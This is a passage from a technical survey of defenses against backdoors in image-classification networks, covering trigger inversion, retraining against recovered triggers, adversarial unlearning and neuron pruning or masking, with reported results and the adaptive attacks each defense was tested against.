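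Wang, Mei and colleagues tested detection on CIFAR-10 with 20 backdoored and 20 clean networks for each attack, and gave the defender ten clean images per class. FeatureRE classified 98% of the networks correctly for BadNets, 93% for WaNet, 95% for the Input-Aware attack and 93% for an attack that uses a photo filter as its trigger. Older methods did well on BadNets but much worse on the rest. K-Arm fell from 100% on BadNets to 50% on the filter attack, where it classified every network as clean. TABOR fell from 93% to between 50% and 55% on the three attacks without a fixed pattern, so its better penalties on pixel patterns did not make up for searching for the wrong kind of trigger.

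FeatureRE repairs the network by reversing the sign of the activations that the feature mask marks. On average across the networks in the repair test, this cut the attack success rate from 96.76% to 0.26% and left clean accuracy nearly unchanged.

An attacker who knows the method can train the backdoor so that its features do not separate from the others. Against this attack, detection accuracy fell to 65%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing on equal numbers of clean and backdoored networks. But the attack also lowered clean accuracy to 87.36%, compared with 94.34% for ordinary BadNets, and an owner who checks accuracy might notice the drop.

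A later method, Unicorn (2023), searches for the form of the trigger as well as its content. According to Reese and colleagues, it learns a function that converts the image from pixels into another representation, such as frequencies, and looks for a mask and pattern there. The triggers it recovered had an average success rate of 95.60% across eight attacks. This doesn't establish that they match the attackers' triggers, because natural triggers also work.

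### Starting from the normal features

FeatureRE must identify the features of a backdoor that the defender has never seen triggered. Xu and colleagues' BTI-DBF (backdoor trigger inversion by decoupling benign features) instead uses the defender's clean images to find the features that serve normal classification, then treats the rest as possible backdoor features.

With A, B and u as before, except that u now marks the normal features, the method minimises over u

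(loss of B(u · A(x))) − (loss of B((1 − u) · A(x)))

using the correct label of each clean image. The network should classify well with the marked features alone and badly with only the remainder. Gradient descent decides how many features to mark, so the defender does not have to set a proportion.

The method then keeps u fixed and trains a generator G, which turns a clean image into a triggered one. It minimises

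(change in the marked features) − (change in the remaining features)

where "change" means the distance between the features of x and those of G(x). The generator therefore learns to leave the normal features alone and disturb the others as much as possible. A limit on the difference between x and G(x) keeps it from replacing the whole picture.

Neither formula includes a target class, so the method needs only one search instead of one per class. After the search, it identifies the target as the class to which the network assigns most of the generated images. On CIFAR-10, the search took 60 seconds. The fastest of the five older methods in the comparison took more than three times as long, and Unicorn took more than twenty times as long. The gap widens on datasets with more classes.

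Xu and colleagues measured how often each method identified the right target class, using 50 searches per attack on CIFAR-10. BppAttack, in the last row, reduces the number of colour levels in the picture.

| Attack | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | Unicorn | BTI-DBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Blended | 100% | 92% | 96% | 100% |
| Clean-label attack of Turner and colleagues | 100% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
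| WaNet | 16% | 18% | 86% | 100% |
| Input-Aware | 18% | 22% | 18% | 100% |
| BppAttack | 16% | 16% | 34% | 98% |

Isolating the normal features accounts for much of this. When Xu and colleagues instead trained the generator on all the features together, the rate fell to between 22% and 68%.

FeatureRE's results here are hard to reconcile with its own paper, where it judged 93% of the WaNet networks correctly. The two tests differ, since a method can detect a backdoor and still name the wrong target. But FeatureRE detects a backdoor by finding a target class, so 18% is surprisingly low. In Xu and colleagues' repair results, FeatureRE oddly did better on the attacks where it rarely named the target. It cut ASR to 0.02% on WaNet and 0.39% on the Input-Aware attack, but left it at 35.42% on BadNets and 40.50% on blended triggers, where it usually named the target. Its performance probably depends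 a lot on the settings. Each paper also compares its own method with older ones, which is a reason to trust the broad pattern more than the exact ranking.

To repair the model, BTI-DBF retrains it on the generated images with their correct labels. In all 16 combinations of attack and dataset, ASR fell below 10% and clean accuracy fell by less than 5 percentage points. The datasets covered CIFAR-10, traffic signs and 100 classes of ImageNet. These results depend on repeating the search. With a single generator, ASR on CIFAR-10 was still 21.54% for BadNets and 31.79% for blended triggers. Alternating between retraining the model and updating the generator reduced these rates to 1.36% and 7.92%. The first generator evidently found only some of the changes that activate the backdoor, even though the search identified the right target class every time.

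BTI-DBF assumes that normal and backdoor features are separable. Xu and colleagues tested this with a version of BadNets whose backdoor features also help to classify clean images, and the repair still cut ASR to 0.78%. BTI-DBF also has no counterpart to the outlier test. On a clean model it would still divide the features and train a generator, so a defender needs another check to find out whether a model has a backdoor.

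### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Another reason faces are difficult for Neural Cleanse is that it tends to reconstruct parts of the target person's face instead of the trigger, as Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *Isolate Trigger*. A pair of recognisable eyes can make the network identify any face as that person, just as the trigger does, and the network spent much longer learning the eyes.

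Their method therefore pushes an image away from its source class instead of towards a target class. It trains a generator to produce features of the source class, reverses the sign of the output and adds it to the image. The prediction then changes to another class, and if the model has a backdoor, that class should often be the backdoor's target. The method records the new predictions for images from each class and picks out the pairs of source and predicted classes that stand out. Sun and colleagues estimate that this speeds up the search by a factor equal to the number of classes, because the method does not have to try each target class in turn.

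The method then restricts where the search may change the image, so that the recovered trigger is accurate enough for repair. The defender trains a second model on the clean set and uses it to estimate which parts of the image matter for ordinary recognition. The search avoids those parts, as well as parts that neither model responds to much. Relying on the second model could be a weakness, because a model trained on a small clean set may be a poor guide to what a much better model has learned.

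Sun and colleagues tested the method on images of digits, traffic signs and faces against six attacks, including two whose triggers overlap with the object in the picture, and report that none evaded it. The method also flags pairs of classes in models without a backdoor. Sun and colleagues count these as natural weaknesses worth repairing, but a defender checking whether somebody tampered with the model would count them as false alarms.

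Other recent work applies inversion to models that match images with text. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) needs only unlabelled images but still runs one search per class. *GARD* (2026) reports that a search designed for small patches identified the wrong target, "screen" instead of "banana", when the trigger covered the whole image.

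## Retraining the weights against the synthesised trigger

Once the search has produced a trigger, the defender can use it to repair the model, usually by fine-tuning on images that carry the trigger but keep their true labels. The reasoning is easiest to follow in the case where the defender already has the attacker's real trigger.

### Repair with the real trigger

The ideal purification loss of Karim and colleagues describes this case. For a clean set of N images, it is

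(1/N) · Σ loss( f(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ )

where δ is the change that the trigger makes to an image and yᵢ is the image's true label. Karim and colleagues compare this training to data augmentation, the common practice of training on altered copies of images (mirrored or cropped ones, for example) so that the network learns to disregard the alteration. With true labels, the trigger is just another alteration to disregard.

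Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested the ideal case of this repair, using real triggered images and a small clean set, on CIFAR-10 networks with ten different backdoors. The average ASR fell from 97.00% to 0.44%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 90.32% to 87.35%.

### Neural Cleanse's retraining

Wang and colleagues retrain the model with the trigger that Neural Cleanse recovers instead of the real one. They take a clean sample of 10% of the original training data, stamp the recovered trigger on 20% of the sample, keep the true labels, and train the model for one epoch. For the traffic signs, the sample is about 3,500 images, of which about 700 carry the trigger. The network that recognises 65 people has only 5,850 training images, so they use all of them.

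For comparison, they repeated the retraining with the attacker's trigger and with no trigger. The table gives the ASR of the attacker's trigger in each case.

| Network | ASR before | After, recovered trigger | After, attacker's trigger | After, clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.90% | 0.57% | 0.29% | 93.37% |
| Traffic signs | 97.40% | 0.14% | 0.19% | 95.69% |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 97.20% | 6.70% | 0.0% | 95.10% |
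| Faces, 65 people | 97.03% | 6.09% | 1.41% | 93.30% |
| Trojan Attack, square | 99.90% | 3.70% | 0.0% | 10.91% |
| Trojan Attack, watermark | 97.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

In the four BadNets networks, one epoch of training on clean images barely affected the backdoor, so the stamped images must have done the repair. In the Trojan Attack networks, clean images alone removed most or all of the backdoor. Wang and colleagues think this is because the Trojan Attack retunes a few chosen neurons, which a little ordinary training can reset, whereas BadNets changes weights in every layer. The repair of the two Trojan Attack networks is therefore weak evidence that retraining works with a poor copy of the trigger, even though their recovered triggers looked nothing like the real ones.

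In the face networks with BadNets backdoors, retraining with the recovered trigger left the attack working on about one face in fifteen, compared with almost none after retraining with the real trigger. The recovered triggers had missing or off-colour pixels. Retraining teaches the network to ignore only the pattern in the training images, so the parts of the real trigger that the copy fails to reproduce may still activate the backdoor in some pictures.

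A defender who tests the repair with the recovered trigger can badly underestimate how much of the backdoor remains. Wang and colleagues tried a different repair on the Trojan Attack network with the square trigger, in which they removed 30% of the neurons in one layer. The recovered trigger's success rate fell to 10.1%, but the attacker's trigger still worked 87.3% of the time.

Clean accuracy changed little in most of the networks. The largest drop was on traffic signs, from 96.51% to 92.91%, but training on clean images alone lowered it slightly further, to 92.02%, so the drop probably came from fine-tuning briefly on a small sample, with or without the trigger. In the Trojan Attack networks, the attack had lowered accuracy from 77.2% to 70.80% with the square trigger and 71.40% with the watermark. Retraining raised it to 79.20% and 78.80%, respectively.

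In BTI-DBF, the inversion method that starts from the normal features, Xu and colleagues add a penalty to the usual retraining loss on clean and triggered images. The penalty grows with the distance between each image's features and those of its triggered version. It discourages the trigger's effect on the features because, with only the usual loss, the later layers could learn to compensate for that effect and still produce the right label.

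### When detection fails

Neural Cleanse normally retrains only against the triggers of the classes it flags. If it flags none, the owner has no reason to repair the model. If it flags the wrong class, the network learns to ignore a pattern that nobody uses, and the attacker's trigger may still work.

Zhu and colleagues report what looks like such a failure. They applied Neural Cleanse to a network with a clean-label backdoor whose trigger is a faint pattern of stripes. The attack success rate was 99.44% before the repair and 99.57% after, and clean accuracy fell by less than a percentage point.

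Their result for WaNet is harder to explain, because ASR fell from 99.90% to 11.36% even though Neural Cleanse rarely found WaNet's target class in Xu and colleagues' tests. The fine-tuning itself may have weakened the backdoor, as it did in the Trojan Attack networks. A low ASR after repair therefore does not prove that the search found the trigger.

Retraining against a wrongly flagged class does little harm. When Wang and colleagues did this in their face networks, clean accuracy fell by less than 1%. Skipping the outlier test and retraining against every recovered trigger removes the dependence on flagging. However, this requires a full search for every class, and it still fails if the search can't represent the trigger.

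### Searching and retraining in a loop

Retraining changes the model, so a trigger recovered beforehand may no longer be the most effective. BTI-DBF benefited from repeating its search after each round of retraining. Adversarial unlearning is built around this repetition, alternating between finding a change that fools the current model and training the model to resist it, usually in many small steps.

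Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, write both steps as one problem. Their method, I-BAU, looks for the weights θ that solve

min over θ, max over δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ C, of (1/n) · Σ loss( f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ )

The inner part searches for the perturbation δ that makes the model do worst on the true labels yᵢ. The outer part adjusts the weights to make that worst case as mild as possible. C limits the size of δ, and the same δ applies to all n clean images because a trigger is supposed to work on any image. Ordinary adversarial training, the standard defense against adversarial examples, has the same form but computes a separate perturbation for each image.

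The formula has no target class, so I-BAU looks for a change that moves images out of their true classes into any others, whereas Neural Cleanse looks for one that moves them into a particular class. I-BAU therefore needs neither a search per class nor an outlier test, and it can be used when the attacker has targeted many classes. Zeng and colleagues regard the older approach, synthesising a trigger and then unlearning it, as a special case that solves the inner and outer parts separately.

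Zeng and colleagues found that the obvious way to solve the problem is highly unstable. It computes a universal perturbation with an existing algorithm, takes a training step against it, and repeats. Over 20 runs, ASR varied a lot from run to run, and within a run it fell slowly and erratically. One cause is that the existing algorithm adds up perturbations computed for each image, which can partly cancel out. The other is that the training step treats δ as the exact worst case, but in practice the search always stops short of it.

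### What the implicit gradient adds

Changing the weights affects the loss in two ways. It changes how the model responds to the current δ, and it also changes which δ the search would find. Plain alternation considers only the direct effect. I-BAU estimates both:

(effect of the weights with δ fixed) + (response of δ to the weights) × (effect of δ on the loss)

The added term matters because the search for δ is incomplete. If the search had found a true maximum inside the size limit, a small change in δ would no longer affect the loss, and the term would be zero.

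A made-up example with a single weight θ shows how the correction works. Let the loss be θ² − (δ − θ)². The worst δ equals θ, so the worst-case loss is θ². At θ = 1, this loss grows at a rate of 2 as θ increases. Suppose the search stops early, at δ = 0.8. With δ fixed there, the loss grows at a rate of only 1.6 as θ increases. But the loss also grows at a rate of 0.4 as δ increases, and the worst δ increases by the same amount as θ. The correction is therefore 1 × 0.4 = 0.4, and adding it to 1.6 gives the correct rate of 2.

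In a real network the correction is only approximate. Computing the response exactly would require inverting a huge matrix of second derivatives, so I-BAU uses a few rounds of an iterative solver instead. The formula for the response is also exact only where the search can no longer improve the trigger, and there the correction is zero. Zeng and colleagues justify using it elsewhere by analogy with other methods that use second derivatives and tolerate errors in them. Their convergence analysis assumes a strongly convex loss, which deep networks don't generally have, so the evidence for the correction is mostly experimental.

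Zeng and colleagues compared I-BAU with six other defenses on two datasets. They report that it performed at least as well as the best of them, and usually clearly better, and that it was the only one to give acceptable results with just 100 clean images.

Xu and colleagues' later tests suggest that this success depends on the dataset. I-BAU left every ASR below 10% on CIFAR-10 and at 0.05% or less on German traffic signs. On 100 classes of ImageNet, however, four of five backdoors kept an ASR above 95%, including the simple BadNets patch at 98.91%. For the blended trigger, the repair also lowered clean accuracy from 72.38% to 53.47%. Xu and colleagues were testing a competing method, and I-BAU might have done better with different settings. Even so, a repair that works on small images may not work on large ones.

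### Fooling the model without finding the trigger

The inner search looks for any perturbation that raises the loss, whether or not it is related to the backdoor. It may keep finding universal adversarial perturbations, which also exist in networks without a backdoor, and training against them may not affect the backdoor.

An inversion method can find the right target class and still produce a trigger that works differently from the real one inside the network. In Xu and colleagues' comparison of inversion methods, one called Pixel identified the target class of the BadNets attack in all 50 searches. But in the network's internal features, the images it produced were about nine times further from real triggered images than those produced by another method, BTI-DBF.

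Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023) define two risks in *Shared Adversarial Unlearning*. The backdoor risk is the ASR on the clean set. The adversarial risk is the share of images outside the target class for which at least one allowed perturbation causes an error. If the allowed perturbations include the attacker's trigger, the backdoor risk can't exceed the adversarial risk. Training that reduced the adversarial risk to zero would therefore also remove the backdoor.

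When Wei and colleagues applied ordinary adversarial training to a backdoored Tiny ImageNet network, the backdoor risk fluctuated during the repair and clean accuracy dropped significantly. Much of the training was on perturbations irrelevant to the backdoor.

### Perturbations that fool both models

Shared Adversarial Unlearning (SAU) filters the perturbations by comparing the model under repair with a copy of the original backdoored model. "Shared" refers to these two models. Each image gets its own perturbation, as in ordinary adversarial training.

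Suppose the trigger makes the original model classify an image of a 7 as a 4. If the attack still works after the repair, the repaired model must also classify the triggered image as a 4. A trigger that still works therefore makes both models predict the same wrong class. The defender doesn't know that the target is 4, but can still check whether the two models make the same mistake.

| Original model's answer for a perturbed 7 | Repaired model's answer | Could it be a trigger that still works? |
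|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | Yes |
| 7 | 4 | No, because the trigger fools the original model |
| 9 | 4 | No, because a working trigger leads both models to the same class |

SAU searches for perturbations like the one in the top row, which cause the same mistake in the original and repaired models, and trains the repaired model until they no longer do. The two models start out identical, so at first they share every such mistake. The requirement that mistakes be shared starts to exclude perturbations only as training changes the repaired model.

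The argument applies to images on which the trigger worked in the original model. It may have failed on others, and a repair could make those images vulnerable. Wei and colleagues' bound on the backdoor risk therefore counts all perturbations that fool the repaired model on those images.

SAU uses a separate perturbation for each image, so it can handle triggers that I-BAU cannot represent. Wei and colleagues object that I-BAU assumes one perturbation works on every image, so it offers no guarantee against the Input-Aware attack or WaNet. SAU only assumes that the difference between each image and its triggered version is within the allowed range, and a warp also produces such a difference. They consider this a mild assumption because attackers want their triggers to be hard to notice. Their objection concerns guarantees and doesn't account for I-BAU's failures in Xu and colleagues' tests.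 I-BAU reduced ASR to 2.88% for WaNet on CIFAR-10 but failed against a fixed patch on ImageNet.

SAU counts a perturbation as unlearned if the repaired model either gives the correct answer or makes a different mistake from the original model. The attack success rate can therefore fall without a matching rise in the label correction rate, so a defender should check both.

### BI-BAU and the missing clean model

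Zhu and colleagues' method, Blind Inversion-Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning (BI-BAU), is based on catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose an earlier skill when it learns a new task. The defender wants the network to forget only the backdoor. Zhu and colleagues treat ordinary classification, the backdoor and the repair as three tasks that the network learns in turn. Using a simplified theory in which the network's output depends linearly on its weights, they conclude that the repair should push the weights back along the direction in which the backdoor moved them. It should also stay at right angles to the direction of ordinary classification to avoid disturbing it.

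The repair should therefore use perturbed images that the backdoored model assigns to the target class but a clean model still assigns to their true class. A real triggered image meets both conditions. A picture of a 7 altered so heavily that it looks like a 4 fails the second, because a clean model would also classify it as a 4.

The defender has no clean model to check against, so Zhu and colleagues treat the task as blind inversion. This means recovering an unknown input from a known output when the process connecting them is also partly unknown, as when sharpening a blurred photograph without knowing what blurred it. In BI-BAU, the unknown input is the perturbed image, the known output is its true label, and the process is the clean model, whose weights are unknown.

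A standard technique for problems with two connected unknowns is expectation-maximisation, which estimates each in turn using the latest estimate of the other. BI-BAU applies it as follows:

- In the expectation step, the model under repair stands in for the clean model. The method searches for perturbed images that the backdoored model assigns to the target class and the stand-in assigns to the true class.
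- In the maximisation step, the method keeps these images fixed and trains the model under repair to give their true labels.

Each round should make the stand-in more like a clean model, which should make the next perturbed images more like real triggered ones. In the first round, the stand-in is still the backdoored model, so no image can fully satisfy both conditions. The search therefore looks for a trade-off between them.

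Each step also has terms derived from the theory of forgetting. The search favours perturbations that shift the features in the direction in which the backdoored model's final layer differs from the current model's. The training penalises changes to weights that matter for clean images and encourages changes to those that matter for perturbed images. If the target class is unknown, the search looks for perturbed images that the backdoored model misclassifies as any other class.

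SAU searches for perturbations that still fool the model under repair, because those reveal what is left to repair, whereas BI-BAU searches for perturbations that leave the image correctly classified by that model, because that suggests the image's content is intact.

Zhu and colleagues tested BI-BAU against eight attacks on CIFAR-10, using 5% of the training data as the clean set. The version that is not given the target class cut the average ASR from 99.64% to 1.41%, while clean accuracy fell from 89.91% to 85.60%. Oddly, the version that is given the target class did slightly worse, leaving an average ASR of 4.80%. In the same test, SAU left 9.96%, Neural Cleanse 28.06% and I-BAU 33.77%.

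The largest accuracy losses came from the two clean-label attacks. For the striped trigger, BI-BAU reduced ASR to 0.51%, but clean accuracy fell from 88.81% to 78.29%. Clean-label attacks make the network learn the trigger together with the real features of the target class, so removing the trigger also damages those features.

Zhu and colleagues also tested the method on four of the attacks with parts removed, to see what each part contributed. Plain adversarial training left an average ASR of 5.32%. Adding only the terms that protect clean accuracy raised accuracy by about two points but also raised ASR to 10.15%. Adding only the terms that target the backdoor lowered ASR to 3.00% but reduced accuracy by more than four points. With both sets of terms, ASR was 1.60%, and accuracy was one point lower than with plain adversarial training.

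Some of the paper's results are inconsistent, which makes the exact rankings doubtful. After BTI-DBF, the ASR for the blended trigger is 5.60% in one table and 82.60% in another, apparently for the same kind of network and dataset. BI-BAU's own result for Narcissus, one of the clean-label attacks, changes from 2.24% to 9.86% between the same two tables.

An attacker who knows about BI-BAU can exploit its trade-off between removing the backdoor and preserving accuracy. Zhu and colleagues trained backdoors whose features lay as close as possible to those of the target class. BI-BAU still reduced the average attack success rate to 5.95%, but clean accuracy fell by 17.61 percentage points to 74.75%.

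### What the inner search costs

Most of the extra computation goes into the search. Each step to improve a perturbation requires running the images through the network and then working backwards to find how each pixel affects the loss, which takes about as long as an ordinary training step. If each update of the weights needs five such steps, the repair takes roughly six times as long as plain fine-tuning with the same number of updates. I-BAU also has to run its solver. Karim and colleagues cite the computation required by I-BAU and similar methods as a reason for developing a repair without an adversarial search.

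The loop still takes less computation than recovering a full trigger for every class. Wang and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse's retraining needs a tenth to a hundredth of the computation of training a model from scratch, so the search for triggers takes the largest share of its computation when there are many classes. Zeng and colleagues report that, when the attacker had targeted a single class, I-BAU was more than 13 times faster than the most efficient method they compared it with.

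Zhu and colleagues timed 20 epochs of BI-BAU on CIFAR-10. It took 418 seconds on a ResNet-18, compared with 308 seconds for standard training. On a larger vision transformer, it took 947 seconds, compared with 578. Neural Cleanse and BTI-DBF were the slowest methods in their comparison. Methods that remove suspicious neurons were typically the fastest, and one took about two seconds.

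## Pruning and masking the neurons that carry the backdoor

Retraining against a synthesised trigger adjusts every weight in the model, although the backdoor may depend on only a few. Pruning methods try to find the neurons that carry the backdoor and set their weights to zero. Masking methods scale suspicious weights down instead. Both build on Gu and colleagues' observation that some neurons in their traffic-sign networks activated only when the trigger was in the picture.

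A defender who had the trigger could measure each neuron's part in the backdoor directly. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *PBP* (not the Nguyen and Tran of WaNet), define a neuron's backdoor sensitivity as

(loss on triggered inputs) − (loss on triggered inputs after removing the neuron)

with the true labels in both losses. If removing a neuron greatly lowers the loss, the backdoor depends on that neuron. The definition considers neurons one at a time, so it can miss neurons that matter only in combination.

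Without triggered inputs, each method needs a substitute for this measure, and the methods differ mainly in the one they use.

### Neurons that stay quiet on clean inputs

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, argue that a network can learn a backdoor because it has spare capacity, so the backdoor should occupy neurons that are dormant on clean inputs. The defender runs a clean validation set through the model, ranks the neurons of the last convolutional layer by average activation, and prunes them one by one, starting with the least active. The defender stops when clean accuracy has dropped by more than a set amount, 4% in the paper's tests.

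The first neurons pruned respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs, so removing them changes nothing. The next ones respond only to the trigger, so ASR falls while accuracy holds. Further pruning removes neurons that the network needs for clean inputs. The defender can't see ASR fall, so they have to keep pruning until accuracy drops. In the three networks Liu and colleagues tested, the backdoor failed only after they had removed 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons.

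Pruning alone cut the attack success rate from 99% to 0% for a face-recognition backdoor triggered by sunglasses, from 77% to 13% for a speech backdoor triggered by noise, and from 98% to 35% for a traffic-sign backdoor. The traffic-sign attack is harder to stop because any wrong answer counts as a success.

Liu and colleagues then designed an attack against their own defense. The attacker trains a clean network, prunes its dormant neurons, and trains the rest on poisoned data, so that the backdoor has to share neurons with normal classification. The attacker then restores the pruned neurons as decoys, lowering their biases to keep them dormant. A defender who prunes the least active neurons removes only the decoys. On the speech network, reducing ASR to 13% now lowered clean accuracy by 55% instead of 4%.

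Fine-tuning on clean data after pruning counters this attack because clean inputs activate the shared neurons, so training can change their weights. Fine-tuning alone does little against an ordinary backdoor, because a neuron that outputs zero on every clean input has a gradient of zero and training does not change its weights. On the speech network with the ordinary backdoor, fine-tuning alone left an ASR of 43.5%, while pruning followed by fine-tuning left 2.0%. With the decoys, the combination left 0%. Clean accuracy fell by at most 0.2 percentage points in any test. The traffic-sign backdoors still succeeded after pruning and fine-tuning 28.8% of the time without decoys and 36.6% with them.

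Later tests show that Fine-Pruning depends heavily on the amount of clean data. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, tested it against a blended trigger on CIFAR-10. The attack success rate was 0.38% with 5,000 clean images, 65.39% with 500, and 99.95% with 50. With 5,000 images, accuracy dropped from 94.82% to 88.26%.

### Neurons that react to changes in their weights

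Wu and Wang's own method, Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), tests how a neuron responds when its weights change. They found that small weight changes chosen to raise the loss on clean images cause more misclassifications in a backdoored network than in a clean one. The backdoored network assigns most of the misclassified images to the target class, even though none of them carries the trigger. A backdoor neuron may be dormant on clean images, but somewhat larger weights can be enough to activate it.

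ANP gives each neuron a neuron mask m, which scales its weights w, and looks for masks that solve

min over m of [ α · L(m · w, b) + (1 − α) · max over δ, ξ of L((m + δ) · w, (1 + ξ) · b) ]

where L is the loss on clean images and b holds the constants that neurons add to their weighted inputs. δ and ξ are the relative changes to the weights and constants of each neuron, and both must stay between −ε and ε. The first term keeps the pruned network accurate. The second term keeps it accurate under the worst allowed change. α sets the balance between them.

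A made-up network with two neurons shows why this singles out the backdoor. Neuron A's activation is the score of the true class, and neuron B's activation times 10 is the score of the target class. On a clean image, A's weighted inputs sum to 10 and its constant is 0, so its activation is 10. B's weighted inputs sum to 2 and its constant is −2, so its activation is 0. The trigger raises B's weighted inputs to 4, which raises its activation to 2 and the target class's score to 20.

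With ε = 0.4, the worst change multiplies A's weights by 0.6, B's weights by 1.4 and B's constant by 0.6. A's activation falls to 6. B's rises to 1.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 2 = 1.6, so the target class scores 16 and the network misclassifies a clean image. The table gives the true class's score followed by the target class's score.

| | Clean image | Clean image, worst change | Triggered image |
|---|---|---|---|
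| Keep both neurons | 10, 0 | 6, 16 | 10, 20 |
| Prune A | 0, 0 | 0, 16 | 0, 20 |
| Prune B | 10, 0 | 6, 0 | 10, 0 |

ANP measures only the first two columns. Pruning B is the only choice that keeps the true class ahead in both, and it also stops the trigger from working.

ANP alternates between making its changes to the weights more damaging and adjusting the masks. After 2,000 rounds, it prunes every neuron whose mask is below 0.2 and restores the others to full strength. Many networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's output to a standard mean and spread and would cancel a change to the weights. In these networks, ANP perturbs and masks the rescaling factors instead. ANP does not fine-tune the network. A ResNet-18 has 4,810 neurons but about 11 million weights, and Wu and Wang credit the small number of masks for the method's ability to work with little data.

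With 500 clean images, Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) of six attacks on CIFAR-10 from 97.59% to 1.15%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.99% to 92.52%. With 50 images, no attack had an ASR above 5.70%, but clean accuracy dropped to between 85.66% and 89.54%.

Real networks can also have very few backdoor neurons. In a small network for handwritten digits, pruning two of the 48 convolutional neurons cut ASR from 99.99% to 0.43% and left accuracy at 99.04%. Wu and Wang also applied ANP only to a later, fully connected layer of the same network. This pruned 150 of 512 neurons, but ASR was still 4.42% and accuracy fell to 92.48%. They suggest that a simple trigger mostly uses neurons in the early layers.

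### Where ANP goes wrong

A more thorough search for the worst change can make the repair worse. When changes could be as large as 40%, one search step per round left an ASR of 0.46% against the blended trigger, while ten steps left 31.34%. With changes this large, a thorough search makes many ordinary neurons look sensitive too, and the backdoor neurons no longer stand out. When changes were limited to 10%, ten steps worked better, leaving an ASR of 0.90% compared with 65.19% for one step.

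The right amount of pruning depends on the network. Wu and Wang found that a ResNet-18 had to lose about 5% of its neurons before ASR was low, while a MobileNet-V2, a smaller network, lost a lot of accuracy beyond that point. They therefore prune neurons whose mask values fall below a threshold, rather than a fixed share of neurons. Thresholds between 0.2 and 0.5 worked on all four network types they tried, but the MobileNet-V2 needed a smaller ε because the search for masks failed to converge with the usual value.

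In *TARE*'s (2026) runs of ANP, pruning a fixed 20% of the neurons removed the backdoor in five of eight cases but destroyed the model in two. The paper's preferred rule is to prune as much as possible without lowering accuracy on the defender's clean images by more than two points. This limits the damage to clean accuracy but does not ensure that the backdoor is gone.

### Masking single weights

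*One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking* (Chai and Chen, 2022) reports that ANP performs worst on small networks and with very small clean sets. In a small network, pruning one neuron removes a large share of the next layer's input. On a reduced VGG network with 500 clean images, ANP lowered accuracy from 86.08% to 55.64% for one of the backdoors. With only ten images, perturbing the neurons no longer made the network predict mostly the target class, so it gave little indication of which neurons to prune.

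Adversarial Weight Masking (AWM) changes two parts of the method. It gives every single weight its own mask, which can stay anywhere between 0 and 1, so the defender doesn't need a pruning threshold. It also searches for a change to the images instead of a change to the neurons. The objective is

min over m of [ α · L(x; m · θ) + β · max over Δ of L(x + Δ; m · θ) + γ · (sum of all masks) ]

where θ holds all the weights and Δ is one perturbation added to every image, with a limit on the sum of its absolute pixel values. The inner search closely resembles the one in I-BAU, and like I-BAU it needs no target class. But I-BAU can change the weights in any way, and AWM can only scale them down, which leaves less room to overfit a tiny clean set. The last term pushes the masks lower.

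With 500 images, adversarial weight masking (AWM) cut the average attack success rate (ASR) of five backdoors on a ResNet-18 from 99.47% to 10.58%, while accuracy fell from 88.17% to 85.15%. A clean network would also have an ASR of about 10%, because Chai and Chen apparently include images that already belong to the target class when they measure it.

In the most extreme test of AWM, the defender has ten images, one per class. AWM reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of all five backdoors to between 8.66% and 10.68%, with accuracy between 69.94% and 78.26%. I-BAU left every ASR at 89% or more. ANP left ASRs between 13.88% and 76.16%, with lower accuracy than AWM in every case. For BadNets, most of the gain in accuracy over ANP came from masking single weights, which raised it from 53.26% to 73.34%. Searching for an image perturbation added another seven points.

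A drop of 10 to 18 points in accuracy is still large, so a defender who can collect a few hundred images should do so. AWM also failed against one faint trigger on the small VGG network, where ASR was 20.54% with 500 images and 45.36% with 50. The limit on Δ also needs some care. If it is too loose, the search finds perturbations far from the real trigger, and training the masks against those lowers accuracy without weakening the backdoor further.

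Later methods build on the idea of soft masks. Karim and colleagues learn soft neuron masks from mixed images instead of searching for a perturbation. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) still searches for perturbations. As *TimeGuard* (2026) describes this method, an inner step computes limited perturbations through the inverse of the pruning mask, and an outer step adjusts the mask to weaken the backdoor while preserving accuracy. If the inverse mask keeps what the mask would remove, the search concentrates on the part of the network that the method has already identified as likely to carry the backdoor.

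### Making the model forget its normal task

Instead of unlearning the backdoor, which would take triggered images, Reconstructive Neuron Pruning (RNP) makes the model unlearn its normal task. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, mostly the same researchers who developed Anti-Backdoor Learning, describe three steps:

- Unlearning: the method trains the model to raise its loss on clean images until its accuracy is no better than guessing. The backdoor survives, since no clean image activates it, and the model tends to assign every clean image to the target class.
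- Recovery: the method freezes the damaged weights and gives each filter a mask, which starts at 1 and can only go down. It then adjusts the masks to lower the loss on the same clean images.
- Pruning: the method goes back to the original model and removes the filters whose masks ended up near 0.

Recovery uses one mask per filter, because retraining the individual weights would mostly undo the unlearning without identifying the backdoor neurons. Li and colleagues believe that the network then reuses these neurons to replace the lost features, which would explain their low mask values. A simpler explanation is that the damaged model assigns every input to the target class and the masks can only turn filters down, so the quickest way to recover accuracy is to turn down the filters that favour that class.

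With 500 clean images, Reconstructive Neuron Pruning (RNP) cut the average attack success rate (ASR) of twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 from 96.34% to 5.03%. Clean accuracy fell from 93.54% to 92.18%. For BadNets, RNP cut ASR from 100% to 0.20% by removing 41 neurons, while Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) removed 94 in the same test. On twelve ImageNet classes, RNP reduced the average ASR of five attacks to 8.87%, and accuracy fell by three percentage points.

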